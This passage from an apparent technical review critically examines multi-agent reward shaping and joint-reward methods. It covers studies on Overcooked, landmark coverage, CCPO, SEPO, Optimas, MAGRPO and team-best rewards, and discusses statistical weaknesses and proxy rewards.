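The comparison is somewhat biased towards the generated rewards. Training runs vary by chance, so the best of several will usually beat a typical run even if all of them use the same reward. If results are normally distributed, the best of eight is on average about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. Urgun and Gungor report no similar selection among runs with the default reward. Their error ranges describe how much one trained team's results vary between episodes, not how much results vary between training runs. Luck is unlikely to explain the result in Coordination Ring,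 but it could account for more of the gain in Cramped Room, where the second-round team earned 27% more than the baseline.

Incentive alignment, one of the measurements, is the correlation between the two agents' additional rewards, and it doesn't involve the team's return. A program that rewarded both cooks for hoarding plates at the same moments would score 1. The measure rose in three of the four layouts, which shows only that the two agents increasingly received rewards at the same time.

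No theorem guarantees that these programs preserve the team's best policies. The added rewards need not cancel over time, and each agent may receive a different one. Clipping limits the size of these rewards, which would bound the loss in team value if a single learner chose the joint policy, but here each agent maximises its own reward. The team return used to select programs estimates how well a particular trained team performs, not how it would perform after more training with the same program. Each candidate trained for only 21 iterations, and a reward that speeds up early learning can later lead agents to policies that are worse for the team.

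### Agents that learn their own shaping rewards

In LCA and the Overcooked study, the designers had information about the whole task when they built the rewards. In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping*, Akella (2025) instead let each agent learn an additional reward from its own observations. Three agents had to spread out over three landmarks without colliding. Every method used the same hand-made bonuses for covering or approaching landmarks and had three training runs of 5,000 episodes.

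| Method | Reported score | Landmarks covered, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent agents with learned shaping | −24.20 | 0.888 |
| Independent agents without it | −23.19 | 0.960 |
| Agents with a shared value network (MAPPO) | 1.92 | 0.273 |

The relevant comparison is between the first two rows, and it shows no benefit from learned shaping. The large gap between those rows and the third relates instead to whether agents should share information during training.

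Even that gap is hard to interpret. The task's own reward consists of negative distances and collision penalties, so it can never be above zero. A score of 1.92 must include some of the hand-made bonuses, and the table doesn't show the team's return. The agents with the highest score also covered the fewest landmarks. Akella calls this a coordination paradox and suggests that these agents found a better overall arrangement. They may instead have collected bonuses for being near landmarks without covering them. The reported effect size of 2.84 is also inconsistent with the published means and standard deviations, which imply about 42.

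Akella argues that the failure is fundamental, because an equilibrium of the agents' individual objectives need not be the best outcome for the team. The Stag Hunt is an example, but learning rewards locally doesn't always fail. If the team reward is a sum of separate parts and no agent affects another's part, each agent can safely maximise its own part. The learned rewards in this experiment were arbitrary functions of what each agent observed and did, so no theorem on shaping covers them. The result is weak evidence against one method in one task.

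### Credit for a language model's contribution

A team of language models may also reach the right final answer even if one model contributed nothing. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* tested its method, CCPO, on pairs of models solving mathematics problems. A Thinker writes reasoning, and a Solver reads it and gives the answer. The Thinker's credit is the pair's result minus the result when the Solver answers alone. The baseline and CCPO each had one training run, on 7,500 problems.

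With one training algorithm, CCPO scored higher than a shared reward in 13 of 18 comparisons across four base models and five tests. On the main test of 500 problems, it scored higher with all four models, by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points. The sampling error of a single score on this test is about two points, so none of these gains is convincing on its own. The largest differences were on a test with only 40 problems, where CCPO scored 15 points higher with one model and 12.5 points lower with another. With a second algorithm and two base models, CCPO scored higher in four comparisons, lower in three and the same in three.

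There may have been little credit to assign. Removing the Thinker from three trained pairs lowered accuracy by only 1.4 to 4.6 points. CCPO also used more computation than the shared reward, because it has to generate and check answers that the Solver produces alone.

The Thinker can't influence the Solver's lone answer, so the proof that such a subtraction leaves the average direction of learning unchanged applies to the Thinker's raw credit. In practice, the method also rescales this credit and limits its size. When answers are either right or wrong, these adjustments can't reverse the Thinker's preference on any one problem, but they can change how much each problem counts in training.

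The proof doesn't cover the Solver, whose reward blends the pair's result with the result it gets alone. The two results have equal weight if the Thinker has made no difference on average, and the pair's result has more weight if the Thinker has helped. If the weights are equal and both results vary by similar amounts, a change that makes the Solver 4 points more accurate alone but the pair 2 points less accurate would count as an improvement.

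In SEPO, a second method in the same paper, the two models grade themselves and each other. Both models receive 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and the grades raise or lower each model's reward by less than 0.2. If one model maximises this reward while its partner's policy stays fixed, the bound from the largest error therefore guarantees a loss of at most 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1, or 20 percentage points of accuracy. This guarantee seems much weaker than necessary, since SEPO did as well as the shared reward or up to 1.4 points better on the main test.

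*Optimas* (2025) extends local rewards to larger systems that combine language models, tools and components that choose between models. Each component has its own reward, which the method keeps aligned with the system's overall performance, so that raising a component's reward should also improve the system. This is close to a factored reward. The method has to keep realigning the rewards because the best change to one component can depend on the others, just as serving soup helps only when the other cook is fetching. Optimas outperformed strong baselines on five real-world tasks.

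If the alignment were exact, any change that raised one component's reward would also raise the system's score, provided the other components stayed the same. Optimising the components one at a time could still stop short of the best score, as with the two agents who would have to lift a crate together. Because the rewards are learned, the alignment is only approximate, so some changes may raise a component's reward but lower the system's score.

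### A joint reward can still be a proxy

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue for giving all the models in a team the same reward. They write that individual rewards need careful design for each role and may give the models conflicting incentives, whereas with a joint reward the models can learn on their own how to specialise. Their method, MAGRPO, generates several joint attempts at each task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. With G independent attempts, including each attempt in the average it is compared with multiplies the average learning step by 1 − 1/G without changing its direction.

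In the programming experiment, one model wrote a helper function and another wrote the main function. The joint reward combined correct structure, valid syntax, the share of tests the program passed and a bonus if the main function used the helper properly. The table gives the average of ten runs for the trained pairs. The tasks came from a standard benchmark and a second set that Liu and colleagues selected because the problems were easier to divide.

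| Models | Tests passed, standard set | Joint reward, standard set | Tests passed, divisible set | Joint reward, divisible set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One larger model, trained alone | 65.6% | – | 66.7% | – |
| Two models without joint training | 42.5% | 53.9% | 40.1% | 54.3% |
| Two models with MAGRPO, one attempt | 61.6% | 83.7% | 71.2% | 86.0% |
| Two models with MAGRPO and error reports | 68.4% | 86.7% | 75.0% | 88.5% |

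Joint training clearly improved the programs, but by less than the rise in the joint reward suggests. On the standard set, with one attempt, the reward rose by 30 points and the share of tests passed rose by 19. Much of the difference came from the bonus for using the helper. The trained pair still passed fewer tests than the single model, which wasn't eligible for that bonus. Liu and colleagues note that some of the standard problems can hardly be divided, which encourages main functions that do little more than call the helper.

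The reward matches its purpose less closely in their writing experiment, in which two models wrote a short and a longer summary of the same online post. The joint reward measured the lengths of the summaries, the overlap in their vocabulary and their use of transition words. Training raised it from 23% to 94.5% of its maximum. None of these measures compares the summaries with the post, so two well-matched summaries of something else could score just as well. Liu and colleagues describe the measures as simple approximations of what a more complex reward model might evaluate.

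A joint reward removes conflicts between the models, and the way MAGRPO compares attempts doesn't change which joint policies are best for that reward. This guarantee covers only what the reward measures. The main experiments include no pair trained on individual rewards, so they show that training together helps but not that a joint reward works better than individual ones.

### Rewarding the team's best outcome

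Jha and colleagues did make that comparison, and their joint reward depends on the team's best outcome. It is

S × (1 − 0.25u),

where S is 1 if at least one agent succeeds and 0 otherwise, and u is the fraction of its total text allowance that the team has used.

They reject two alternatives, the sum and the average of the agents' successes. They argue that a sum would make a larger team worth more merely because it is larger. With an average, each agent would gain by having the right answer itself, so agents would tend to work alone and then try to win the others over. An average can also fail to reward agents for splitting up a search. Suppose an exit is equally likely to be behind any of four doors, and each of four agents can check one. If all four check the same door, they all succeed a quarter of the time, so the average success is 0.25. If they split up, exactly one agent succeeds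 every time, and the average is again 0.25. Scoring the team by its best outcome distinguishes the two plans, because the team finds the exit 25% of the time in the first case and always in the second.

Because of the penalty for text, the reward doesn't exactly match the success rate. A team that always succeeds but uses its whole allowance gets a reward of 0.75, while one that succeeds 80% of the time and uses a tenth of its allowance gets 0.78. But the reward always lies between 0.75 × S and S, so a team that maximises its expected reward succeeds at least 75% as often as the most successful team possible. This guarantee holds only if the agents find the best joint policy, which training doesn't ensure.

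The comparison with individual rewards shows that generated reward can be a misleading measure of performance. Towards the end of training in the maze, both kinds of team found the exit in 89% of episodes, but agents earned about 0.20 each with individual rewards and 0.79 each with the joint reward. The episode ended as soon as one agent reached the exit, so only that agent received an individual reward. The four individual rewards added up to exactly the team reward.

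In the number-sharing task, several agents could submit the right list, so individual rewards could add up to four times the team reward. With weights of ¼, they still satisfy the domination condition, because the average individual reward can't exceed the highest one. The individual rewards gave a valid lower bound on the team's value in both tasks, but teams trained on them did well only in the maze, where agents could use their teammates' reports to find the exit themselves. In the number-sharing task, many agents stopped communicating.

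Silence is an equilibrium under the joint reward too, because if none of the four agents sends its number, one agent that starts sending doesn't give anyone a complete list. Training avoided this outcome, perhaps because in about half of the teams every agent was already sending its number early on. Teams that shared their numbers efficiently succeeded more often, and the joint reward reinforced what they did. The success rate rose from 1.6% before training to 93%.

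Communication also helped in the maze, where any agent could succeed alone. Teams trained with the joint reward found the exit 70% of the time without messages and 90% of the time with them. When four agents were trained alone, at least one found the exit 80% of the time, but the difference from the communicating teams was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The skills carried over only partly to larger teams. In teams of eight, agents trained in teams of four solved the number-sharing task more than twenty times as often as agents trained to imitate successful attempts, but in teams of sixteen, all methods struggled. Jha and colleagues give a bound that helps explain why. If each number reaches a given teammate and is recorded correctly with probability q, independently of the others, a given agent in a team of N obtains all the numbers with probability qᴺ⁻¹. The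 probability that at least one agent does so is therefore at most Nqᴺ⁻¹. With q = 0.7, a team of sixteen can succeed at most about 8% of the time, however well its reward matches the team's goal.
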